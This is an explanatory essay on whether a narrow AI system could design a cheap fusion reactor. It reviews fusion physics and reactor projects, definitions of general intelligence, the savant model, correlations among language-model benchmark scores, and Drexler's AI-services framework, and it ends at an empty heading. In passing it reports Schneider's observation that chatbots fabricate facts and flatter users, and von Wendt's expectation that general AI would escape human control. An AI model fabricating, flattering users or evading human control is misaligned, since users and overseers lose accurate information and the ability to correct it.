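# Could a narrow AI system design a cheap fusion reactor without general intelligence?

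## What is being asked: fusion power, cheapness, narrow and general systems

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the stars, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Since the 1950s physicists have tried to build a fusion machine that delivers more electricity than it consumes, but none exists yet. Much of the AI in fusion research does a single job, such as shaping a magnet coil or predicting when the hot fuel will become unstable. Such systems are narrow, or specialised, meaning they are competent at a small, fixed family of tasks and of little use outside it. Could a narrow system design a cheap fusion reactor, or does the work take general intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations?

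The answer affects whether anyone needs to build general AI to get its benefits. Abundant clean energy is one of the main benefits enthusiasts expect from it, and many people want the energy but are uneasy about general AI. If narrow systems can deliver results on that scale, society could have much of the benefit without general AI. If they cannot, human engineers can still work with narrow tools, as most fusion researchers do today, and doing without general AI would mostly mean a longer wait.

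### The reaction and the machines

The easiest fusion reaction to achieve joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. The helium nucleus is electrically charged, so a magnetic field can hold it while it heats the surrounding fuel. The neutron has no charge, so it flies straight out with four-fifths of the energy. A power plant has to stop it in a thick layer around the fuel, called the blanket, and make electricity from the heat.

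The blanket must also breed tritium, which decays with a half-life of about twelve years and hardly occurs in nature. Neutrons strike lithium in the blanket and split it into tritium and helium. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and frees one neutron, but the steel absorbs some of these neutrons, so designers add a material such as lead or beryllium that multiplies them. The margin for breeding enough tritium is thin, and no fusion machine has yet bred the tritium it burns. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running, while common estimates of the world's civilian stock are a few tens of kilograms.

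Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only above 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of free nuclei and electrons, and no solid wall can hold it. A tokamak holds it in a ring-shaped chamber with magnetic fields. In a plain ring-shaped field, particles drift outwards into the wall, so the field lines need a twist. A tokamak produces the twist by driving a large electric current through the plasma. That current can collapse within milliseconds and release its energy into the machine, an event called a disruption. A stellarator, also ring-shaped, gets the twist from external coils with complex three-dimensional shapes. It needs no large plasma current and can run steadily, but its coils are hard to design and make.

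Inertial confinement compresses fuel until it ignites, without using magnetic fields to contain it. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule in the can, which makes the rest of the capsule implode. A hot spot at the centre ignites, and the burn spreads outwards through the denser fuel before the fuel flies apart.

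### Triple product and gain

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a plasma must achieve to be useful. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his analysis to a plasma that runs steadily. Heat going in must equal heat going out:

H + A = R + 3nTV/τ

H is the heating from outside, A is the heating by the helium nuclei, and R is the loss by radiation. The last term is the heat that leaks away, where n is the density of the fuel, T is its temperature in energy units, V is its volume, and τ is the energy confinement time, which is how long the plasma would take to leak as much heat as it contains. Because both A and R grow with the square of the density, dividing the equation by n²V leaves only a dependence on the temperature and the product nτ. Multiplying nτ by T gives the triple product, nTτ, which is the usual single measure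 of a plasma's quality.

For deuterium-tritium fuel, the required triple product is lowest at about 14 kiloelectronvolts, or roughly 160 million degrees. At that temperature, a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV s per cubic metre is enough for the fusion power to equal the heating the fuel absorbs. At 2.9 × 10²¹, the plasma ignites, meaning it stays hot without outside heating. Density and confinement time can be traded against each other, but neither can be traded against temperature. Below 4.3 kiloelectronvolts, a plasma radiates more energy than its own reactions put back, however dense it is. Ranking machines by triple product can therefore mislead. The American tokamak TFTR holds the triple-product record for tokamaks because its plasma was exceptionally hot, yet the European tokamak JET produced more fusion power per unit of heating.

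That ratio, fusion power divided by the heating power applied, is the gain, Q. At Q = 1 the two are equal. A power plant needs a good deal more, because heat turns into electricity with losses and the heating equipment wastes some of the electricity it draws. Wurzel and Hsu's formula for the net electrical output, as a multiple of the electricity that the plant feeds back into itself, comes to

G = e × h × (Q + 1) − 1

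where e is the efficiency of turning heat into electricity and h that of turning electricity into heating. Take 40 percent for e and 50 percent for h, as an illustration. A machine with Q = 4 then just keeps itself running and sells nothing. With Q = 20 it sells 3.2 units for every unit it feeds back. Wurzel and Hsu think that practical power needs a Q of about 20 or more with magnetic confinement, and about 100 or more with lasers.

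Gain is a poor guide to cheapness, though. The same paper treats economics and social acceptance as measures of progress just as important as gain. According to the paper, most private fusion companies have chosen approaches with weaker plasma results to date because they expect those approaches to lead more easily to an affordable plant.

### Where the machines stand at the end of 2026

Shankland (2026) reports in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine, NIF, has passed Q = 1. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, reports that the machine's best shot, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. The laboratory has since lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it refurbishes worn equipment.

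The gain of 4.13 compares the fusion output only with the laser light that reaches the target. Hurricane (2024), a physicist at Livermore, puts the energy in the facility's capacitor banks at 300 to 400 megajoules, so the record shot returned between 2 and 3 percent of what the banks held. A plant with a laser this inefficient would need a gain of roughly 400 just to power itself, according to the formula above. NIF's results are good evidence about the physics of ignition but weak evidence about power stations, because NIF was not built to be one.

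No tokamak has reached a gain of Q = 1. JET came closest, with 0.64 in 1997. Its later campaigns aimed at long pulses. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that a single JET shot in 2023 produced 69 megajoules, more than any earlier fusion experiment, at a gain of 0.37.

Two tokamaks under construction are meant to do better. One is SPARC, in Massachusetts, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is keeping small by using new superconducting magnets with very strong fields. The company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in July 2026 that SPARC was about 80 percent complete but gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables list it for 2027.

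ITER, an international project in southern France, is far larger. Its target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, and it will send no electricity to the grid, according to *World's largest engineering project begins to recreate the Sun's energy on Earth* (2025). ITER (2026) announced in July that it had installed the sixth of nine sections of the machine's core, almost six months ahead of schedule. The last large part of the core reached the site in early October. According to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, experiments with hydrogen and deuterium are scheduled to begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

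No magnetically confined plasma has yet supplied most of its own heat. A person or program designing a tokamak power plant today is therefore extrapolating from machines that have not reached Q = 1.

### What "design a cheap reactor" can mean

The weakest reading is component design, which means optimising one part of a reactor within a concept that people have already chosen. NIF's fuel capsule is an example. Its carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which protects the fuel from heating up too early. Designers used to put the tungsten in a layer with sharp edges. Simulations indicated that the edges cause instabilities that mix shell material into the fuel, so the team switched to a concentration that rises and falls gradually. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reports that two shots with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons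 as the nearest comparable shot with the old one.

This sort of problem suits a computer because it has something to vary (here the tungsten profile), a simulator that predicts the result of each change, and a score that ranks the results. The score is called the objective function, and an optimiser is designed to raise or lower it. For a capsule, it might be the neutron yield. For stellarator coils, it might be the error in the magnetic field plus a penalty for coils that bend too sharply to manufacture. People write the objective function, and the optimiser does not account for anything they leave out.

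The bottleneck is usually the simulator, since one run can take hours or days. Engineers get round this with a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulator. They run the full code thousands of times, train a neural network or a simpler statistical model on the results, and have the optimiser evaluate designs with that model, which takes a fraction of a second. A surrogate is reliable only near the cases it was trained on. An optimiser also tends to find designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates, so engineers have to recheck the best designs with the full code.

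Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has begun to automate more of this loop. Its Multi-Agent Design Assistant uses a specially trained language model to turn a designer's request into input files for a physics code. In one demonstration, according to the laboratory, the software started from a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule and a plain-language request, ran thousands of simulations and produced a new target design. This is still component design, because people had already chosen lasers, a capsule and the purpose of the shot.

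Plant design is the larger task of producing a complete power plant design in which all the parts fit together. The parts constrain one another. Stronger magnets allow a smaller machine, but a smaller machine concentrates the neutrons on less wall, so the wall wears out sooner. The magnets also still need the same thickness of shielding, which has to fit in less space. The designer has to decide how much wear to accept for how much saving, and no single simulator covers all of these effects.

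ARC, the power plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to build after SPARC, is a current example. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers by 58 scientists, whose simulations give about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and 400 megawatts of net electricity. The company's chief engineer for the concept claimed that "if we build the ARC tokamak and power plant as we intend, it'll work". This is the company's view of its own product, and it acknowledges in the same announcement that only data from SPARC will reduce the uncertainty in some areas. The papers cover the plasma's performance, stability, exhaust heat and disruptions. A full plant design would also have to settle the breeding blanket, maintenance and cost.

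On the strongest reading, a cheap fusion reactor is a built plant that sells electricity at a competitive price. That price depends on construction, financing and running time as well as on physics. A design alone leaves most of the work undone. The five European sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel took more than two million working hours and 750 kilometres of welds, according to 24tv.ua, and the last sector took 16 years to make.

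Much of the disagreement about narrow AI and fusion comes from confusing these readings. A program that finds better coils shows that narrow systems can design components, but leaves open whether any could choose a design for a whole plant. Conversely, no narrow system could produce a working cheap reactor by itself, but this doesn't show that the design requires general intelligence, because a general system would also need factories, test stands and years of operation. To compare them fairly, we should assume both have the same laboratories and builders, and ask which parts of the thinking each can take over.

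### Narrow in what respect?

"Narrow", like "design", can mean several things. A system can be narrow in its training data, if it learned only from plasma simulations, or in its competence, if it can do only one kind of task. It can also be narrow in its permitted outputs, if its operators restrict what it can emit, or in its use, as when a company buys a general-purpose model (a large model with broad training, usable for many tasks) and uses it only to write simulation files.

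A system can have very narrow outputs and still have general competence. Imagine a system that outputs only reactor drawings, but chooses a wall material by reasoning about metallurgy, a regulator's likely objections, the habits of maintenance crews and the world's tungsten supply. It has the competence of a whole engineering firm. If it drew an excellent reactor, that would show that a general reasoner can design one while producing only drawings, but it would not be evidence that narrow competence is enough.

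Livermore's design assistant is a milder case. Its use is narrow, but a language model that can follow a sketch and a request in plain English can probably do more than capsule design requires. Restricting the training data doesn't guarantee a narrow system either. The full documents of a large fusion project would include contracts, safety cases, chemistry and staff disputes, and a model trained on all of them might learn a good deal besides plasma physics.

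Whether designing a fusion reactor requires general intelligence is a question about competence. Limits on a system's outputs and use matter more for safety. "Narrow" can refer to any of these, so anyone who reports that "a narrow AI" has done something in fusion should say which sense they mean.

### General intelligence as a matter of degree

The most useful definition of general intelligence here comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They use "agent" to mean anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and "environment" to mean whatever responds to those actions, such as a game, a laboratory or a market. They give Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, as an example of what the definition excludes. If the rules of chess changed,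 Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

They also give the definition a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent π can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it, and simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate Υ in practice, because no general procedure computes K. The weighting is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects simplicity as the basis for the weights. Other critics doubt that a single scale of intelligence makes sense.

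These objections leave intact the informal definition and the formula's use of a numerical score with no threshold at which an agent becomes general. Deep Blue scores very highly in one environment and close to zero in the others. A system that could handle plasma physics, neutron damage, magnet engineering and cost estimates would be far more general than Deep Blue and far less general than an ordinary engineer, who can also negotiate with a supplier and notice that the brief was wrong. The question of whether reactor design "needs general intelligence" therefore has no yes-or-no answer until one specifies how wide a range of environments the work involves and how many of them are new to the designer.

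## The savant model: great ability in one field and little in others

Legg and Hutter's formula combines an agent's performance in many environments into one number, so an agent that does passably in all of them can get the same score as one that excels in a few and fails in the rest. The savant model of AI treats the second, uneven profile as normal for machines. On this view, a system can be far better than humans in a narrow field, such as reactor design, and far worse in others, such as following a recipe, without ever having had ordinary all-round competence.

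### Human savants

The name comes from savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive impairment has one or more outstanding skills. According to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant children with autism*, the skills usually fall into five areas: music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial work. Savants usually also have an exceptional memory, but only in the area of their skill. About half of savants are autistic, and 10 to 30 percent of autistic people have an exceptional ability. Older texts say "idiot savant", which is now offensive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that many autistic people dislike the newer label too, partly because of the stereotype behind it.

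A calendar calculator can name the weekday of almost any date across decades or even centuries. This takes less computation than it appears to, because the calendar is a small system. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two when the span includes a 29 February. Over 28 years the shifts normally add up to 35 days, or five weeks, and the pattern starts again. Century years without a leap day break this cycle, but a longer cycle of 400 years has no exceptions. According to *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, savants seem to extract these regularities through obsessive attention to calendars. The mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway also had the skill, and the paper suggests that it is rare in other people mainly because few of them care to learn it.

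*In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* describes savants as using rules flexibly and even creatively, not just relying on rote memory. After seeing only a few calendars, a savant can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as he or she can name the weekday of 31 July 1914. This is real learning, but it is poor evidence about invention, because other people had already fixed the rules of the calendar, every question about it has one right answer, and anyone can check the answer in seconds. Someone inventing a reactor has to work out which questions matter and may wait years to find out whether an answer was right.

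A human savant's skill rests on a broad set of abilities that most people take for granted, so savants do not show that a great skill can exist without general abilities. Someone with savant syndrome can usually recognise objects, find the way around a house and understand a good deal of speech. Deep Blue could do none of these things.

### Tooby's collectives of specialists

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, thought that ordinary minds consist of savants too. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he argued that any mental program that makes its owner clever in one area also makes that owner stupid in others. The world has far more structure than any brain or computer can represent, so a useful mental program has to compress it by discarding nearly everything. For example, a program for predicting how objects fall can leave out facial expressions, which makes it efficient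 at that task but useless for reading faces.

Tooby concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence. In his view, humans are clever because evolution combined many specialised programs whose blind spots only partly overlap. Only a tiny fraction of the possible programs have evolved, so he expected engineers to build new kinds of "idiot savant" and link them into collectives.

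Tooby acknowledged that specialised programs are hard to combine. The combined system has to identify which problems each program helps with and use it only on those. Programs that store information in different forms need common formats and translation between them. When two programs conflict, something has to determine which takes priority. Tooby experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling competed with his need to climb to safety. Natural selection solved these problems by testing whole bundles of programs over many generations. A company trying to combine specialised programs for magnets, neutrons and costs to design one power plant has no such process to rely on.

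The essay offers no experiment in support of the law, and later results count against Tooby's doubt that general intelligence would appear just because computers got bigger. Kearns (2026) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* how researchers found that a single method, training ever larger networks to predict text, improves translation, summarising and question answering all at once. Such a network may well contain specialised parts, but nobody had to design each one.

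### Schneider's savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider applies the word "savant" to these same language models. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she contrasts them with "strict AGI", a machine that matches a normal human's cognitive abilities. Chatbots can draw on much of the internet to answer a question and can write ten pages in seconds. They also fabricate facts, flatter their users and sometimes behave erratically, in ways that normal adults mostly don't. Her examples come from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and the list of faults will date, but her argument depends only on chatbots' abilities being uneven. To produce strict AGI, engineers would have to reduce the superhuman skills to human level, and she sees no reason why anyone would do that. AI might therefore surpass humans in every respect without ever having had a human's mix of abilities.

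Schneider's savants are not narrow, however. She puts chess and Go programs in a separate class of domain-specific systems and counts chatbots as general intelligences because they combine material from many subjects. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* goes further, saying it is hard to see how today's AI is not already general. Schneider's category therefore supports the idea of a reactor designer that is brilliant at some things and unreliable at others, but offers little support for one with no competence outside fusion. Citing "savant AI" as proof that narrow systems suffice confuses uneven ability with narrow ability.

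### Chilson and Schwitzgebel against the ladder

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, build on Schneider's work and give the most careful defence of the savant model. They argue against picturing intelligence as a ladder, with narrow AI on the lower rungs, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top.

They first criticize the middle level, "human-level" intelligence. The standard shifts because people stop treating an ability as a mark of intelligence once machines acquire it, as happened with chess. It is also vague. Ranking a machine against a person would mean listing the kinds of mental task, weighting them and combining the scores, and for any set of weights there is an equally plausible set that gives a different ranking. Finally, it is arbitrary. Humans learn languages easily but can hold very little in working memory, and this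 mix of abilities is the standard only because we are human.

Their next premise concerns general intelligence, which they define much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The possible goals and environments are too numerous and varied to weight neutrally. General intelligence therefore varies by degree along a huge number of dimensions, and any single score for it depends on someone's arbitrary choice of weights.

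Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that superhuman performance at one kind of task does not justify assuming ability at other kinds, and that a bizarre failure does not disprove great ability. Image classifiers, for instance, work well in a huge range of conditions, yet a change to an image that no human would notice can make them mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute critics' claim that such errors prove the classifiers understand nothing. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which indicated that the classifiers respond consistently to features that people cannot see. Humans also make errors when they see optical illusions, and nobody takes those errors as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

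### Are humans general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that humans seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers beat him easily. He looks good at chess because the rest of us are so bad at it. Walking feels simple because evolution honed it for survival, but engineers find it very hard to reproduce.

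Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it matters little for reactor design, because most possible problems are patternless and nobody wants them solved. It matters more how well human abilities cover the problems that engineers actually meet. They cover many of them, as human work in fields as different as plasma physics and contract law shows.

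After discussing the limits of humans, the paper recommends that AI systems specialise, with different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method beats the others when performance is averaged over all possible problems. With finite resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that takes on many. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at each, if the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters.

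The theorems average over all possible problems, so they reveal little about problems that share a structure, and the branches of reactor engineering share a great deal of mathematics and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common. The AI they recommend could quickly learn to beat humans at any task humans can do, so it would be extremely general by Legg and Hutter's informal definition.

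### Test scores that rise together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also has a gap. Height, weight and arm span are different things, so there is no one true formula for a person's size, but a tall person still probably has long arms. Similarly, whether skill in one field is evidence of skill in another depends on how strongly the two are correlated, which no argument about how to weight them can settle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do address the correlation, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills correlate poorly, but most of the data on mental tests point the other way.

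In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human test scores at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. To summarise such correlations, statisticians look for the single weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair correlates equally, at r, that sum captures

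share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at r = 0.45, a single common factor accounts for about 50 percent of the variance in scores. In real sets of tests, the share is typically 40 to 50 percent. Psychologists call this factor g, for general intelligence, and the choice of tests has little effect on it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which g scores from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, as well as evidence that g predicts performance at school and at work.

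Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 of them on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The average correlation was 0.73, and a common factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. Some of Krakauer's figure comes from newer models beating older ones at nearly everything, but 77 percent remained after he removed the trend over time.

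Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rule against inferring ability in one field from ability in another is therefore too strict for language models. At a correlation of 0.73, models' scores on one test account for about half of the variation in their scores on another. An engineer who knows that a model is excellent at mathematics has some reason to expect it to be good at physics questions too.

### What a common factor leaves open

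A common factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, so it does not prove that each of them has a single thing called general intelligence. The same correlations would appear if, as Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, every test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small mental processes. They would also appear if abilities helped one another grow, as reading helps vocabulary.

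For language models, the explanation may simply be size. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a proxy for model size. When he included size in the statistical analysis, that factor disappeared and the analysis fitted the data better. Size is unlikely to explain everything, though, since Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters.

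The choice of systems and tests matters more for fusion. All the systems in these studies were language models, which learn from text on a huge range of subjects. The studies did not include narrow systems such as Deep Blue or a surrogate model of a plasma, which would have failed every test. Correlations among systems built to be broad cannot show how narrow a capable system could be. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post, makes a similar point about people: g reflects correlations among human abilities and does not imply that humans are good at everything. The tests also covered a limited range of abilities. Ilić and Gignac had no test of spatial ability and warn that this may have inflated their common factor. That gap matters for fusion because designing a stellarator coil is largely a spatial problem.

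Krakauer thinks the factor is already weakening as companies specialise their models. Its share fell from 92 percent among models from the year to March 2024 to 77 percent among those from the following six months, but with seven models in each group, this is only weak evidence. He also reports that, once he subtracts the common factor, skill at some tasks seems to reduce skill at others. I would not rely on that result, because the subtraction itself creates negative correlations. With five tests of nearly equal weight, the remainders for each model add up to nearly zero, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

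### A savant at reactor physics

Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not discuss fusion, but the savant model implies that a system could be superb at reactor physics and useless at everything else. It might find magnetic fields that no physicist would have thought of, yet be unable to write to the company that makes the magnets. The evidence about common factors does not rule this out.

The model also affects how engineers should check such a system's work. When they review a colleague's design, they often assume that someone who got the hard parts right, such as the turbulence, also got the easy parts right, such as leaving room for the coolant pipes. That assumption would be unsafe with a savant system, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect surprising errors even inside a system's best field. Reviewers would have to check the obvious things too. But they would have no reason to reject a good coil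 design because the system had failed a simple riddle.

The savant model does not specify how wide the field of excellence has to be. A system that excels only at plasma shapes is a savant, and it can do component design. Plant design would require skill at so many kinds of problems that we would learn very little about a system by calling it a savant.

### Possible, and easiest to build

Even if a savant could design a whole plant, it might not be the easiest system to build for the job. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with a toy model in which every mind has a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. If the same effort could produce a mind with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) or (100, 5, 5), the products would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist would be the one to build. This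 result depends entirely on invented assumptions about how much effort each mind takes. If the same effort could produce (15, 15, 15), the product would be 3,375 and the generalist would be the better choice.

The post treats Tooby's problem of joining specialists the same way. Suppose combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) produces only (21, 21, 5), because the two fit together badly. The pair has a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 each had alone. If they combined perfectly, as (100, 100, 5), it would be 50,000. The case for networks of specialised services depends heavily on which of these outcomes is closer to the truth.

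A commenter on the post pointed out that humans took up chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced a species specialised in either, which suggests that developing a general learner that then specialises can be quicker than starting with a specialist. The reply was that humans needed a long time and a great deal of inherited knowledge, and that evolution is a doubtful guide to engineering.

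Language models are a better guide than evolution, and they support the commenter's view. By Krakauer's account, companies in 2023 and early 2024 mostly followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data, and their models improved on all the core benchmarks together. The breadth came from the training text, so nobody had to pay for each subject separately. A fusion company can start from such a model and pay only for the extra training, while millions of other users share the rest of the cost. For a task with a good simulator and a clear score, such as shaping a coil, the company doesn't need that breadth, and a small specialised program is cheaper. But much of what a plant designer needs to know is in reports, standards and contracts written in ordinary language. A general system may well be the easiest to build for that work, even if a savant could in principle do it.

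## The case that a set of specialised systems is enough

No human engineer could design a fusion power plant alone. At a project such as ITER, some people work on the plasma and others on magnets, neutron shielding, cooling or cost, and nobody understands all of it in depth. If people can divide the work like this, a set of narrow AI systems might be able to as well, even if none of them could design the plant alone.

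The argument is that no single system has to be general, because engineers already divide a power plant into parts. Each part has limits and a measurable goal, so a narrow system can work on it. People or fairly simple software can then pass results between the systems and settle conflicts. Few people dispute that engineers divide the work, and fusion researchers already use specialised software for many of the parts. Most of the disagreement is about whether the results can be joined in this way.

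Human teams seem like stronger evidence for specialised systems than they are, because human specialists also have general intelligence. A magnet engineer may know little about tritium, but if she notices a coolant pipe running through the space for her coil, she tells someone, even though that isn't one of her listed duties. Companies get much of their coordination this way without planning for it, and narrow systems would not provide it.

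### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objects to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world, and prefers to think of AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs some task with limited time and resources. His standard example is translation. A program might need to know chemistry to translate a chemistry book well, but it only turns one text into another.

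The system in that example has broad competence, though its outputs are narrow. Drexler cares mainly about whether a system does a bounded job, and doesn't mind if it knows a great deal. His model therefore gives less support than one might expect to the idea that narrow competence is enough.

He also separates learning from competence. In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) pointed out that people call children intelligent because they can learn, and experts intelligent because they can solve hard problems. In principle, an expert who lost the ability to learn could keep the expertise. A company can already train a machine learning system and then sell a copy that no longer learns. A program that designs magnets would not need the ability to learn other trades.

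That machinery still has to exist somewhere, because a large project keeps producing jobs that no existing system can do. For each one, someone has to define a new system's purpose, build, test and deploy it, then collect feedback and improve it. Drexler treats each step as a task AI can gradually take over, so that developing new AI services becomes an AI service itself.

He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a task arrives, software turns its description into a long list of numbers and looks for services with similar lists, much as a shopping site matches a search to a product. If no service covers the task, a slower system trains a new specialist to do it. If that fails, an even slower and more expensive research system looks for a better training method or network design.

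This scheme would be harder to apply to the parts of a fusion reactor that no existing service can design. A pump that pushes liquid metal through a strong magnetic field, for example, may differ too much from ordinary pumps, and a new specialised system would need training data. A good simulator, where one exists, can generate that data. But if no one has exposed a material to years of fusion neutrons, someone has to run that experiment first.

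Drexler cites a translation network containing thousands of small "expert" networks as evidence that machines benefit from dividing their work. A managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of these experts. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them. But the developers trained the whole network together on one objective, so the result shows only that specialists can form inside a larger system. It doesn't show that specialists built by separate teams can be joined.

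### Design as a service

Drexler applies the model to engineering design. In his scheme, the top layer turns a client's request into a rough concept through dialogue, which can include sketches. A second layer converts the concept into formal specifications. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and repeats the process. A library stores good results for later projects. Livermore's design assistant for fuel capsules already does something like this on a small scale.

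He expects real systems to divide the work more finely, because designing computer chips takes different methods from designing aircraft structures. Combining diverse subsystems into one design is, in his view, another specialism with its own methods. He thinks the manager of a project such as a chemical plant needs only a limited part of what the chemists and mechanical engineers know. If that is also true of a fusion plant, the layer that combines the specialised systems' work can be fairly simple.

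Drexler makes two concessions that matter for fusion. The first is that automated search needed people to define what to search through, and in 2019 he expected this to remain true for some time. An optimiser can search through designs for stellarator coils, but someone has to decide that the machine should be a stellarator. The second is that the C in "comprehensive AI services" "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning that the complete collection of services, including the service of making new ones, is general AI.

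Drexler claims that general intelligence doesn't have to take the form of one agent. Cheap fusion without general AI would have to come from something more modest than his full model, a fixed set of systems that covers fusion and cannot extend itself. Whether a fixed set would be enough depends on how many unforeseen jobs turn up.

Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted the state of AI quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. They weaken one of his supporting arguments from 2019, which was that AI systems were specialised by default and that generality was hard to achieve. A company can now buy a ready-made language model with broad abilities, and may well use it to connect the specialised systems.

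### Narrow tools and the people who design them

The writer Karl von Wendt makes a broader case in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023). He observes that past technical advances served particular purposes. Cars cannot fly and helicopters are impractical for a trip to the supermarket, but a world with such specialised machines would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century. He sees no sign that specialised technology is near its limit, and lists energy generation among the fields with the most left to gain. He thinks many systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could achieve almost anything by working with one another and with people.

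The history of technology doesn't quite support this, because people with general intelligence invented narrow products such as cars. Von Wendt shows that narrow products are very useful, but he leaves open whether a narrow system could have designed them. His argument works much better if human engineers keep doing the general thinking, and he does say that narrow AI mostly works in combination with people who give it problems and apply the results.

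He concedes that a self-improving general system would probably do things that no network of narrow systems could, and that building all the specialists might be harder and more expensive. He accepts these drawbacks because he expects general AI to escape human control. He also acknowledges that interacting narrow systems might together form something like a general one. His later piece, *A song for a better future with AI*, is more optimistic about narrow tools and says they could achieve almost everything that general AI could.

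A reader of the 2023 essay compared general AI to stem cells, which can turn into any tissue but are especially prone to cancer. An adult body has only about 200,000 of them among more than 30 trillion cells, and specialised cells do nearly all the work. But the comparison can also be used to argue for general AI, because every specialised cell descends from a general one.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* bets that 1,000 specialised networks will beat one general system, given equal data and computing power and a real business or military objective. Its argument is that the general system takes longer to train, needs more checks and runs more slowly. This is plausible for 1,000 separate jobs, but designing a reactor is one objective that someone has to divide into jobs, and the bet leaves out that work.

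Some valuable results may not require dividing the work. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, which is mostly about general AI, allows that a fairly narrow system might search through arrangements of atoms and find a way to manufacture things with atomic precision. Unlike plant design, that would be a single search, however large.

### Building a stellarator in subtasks

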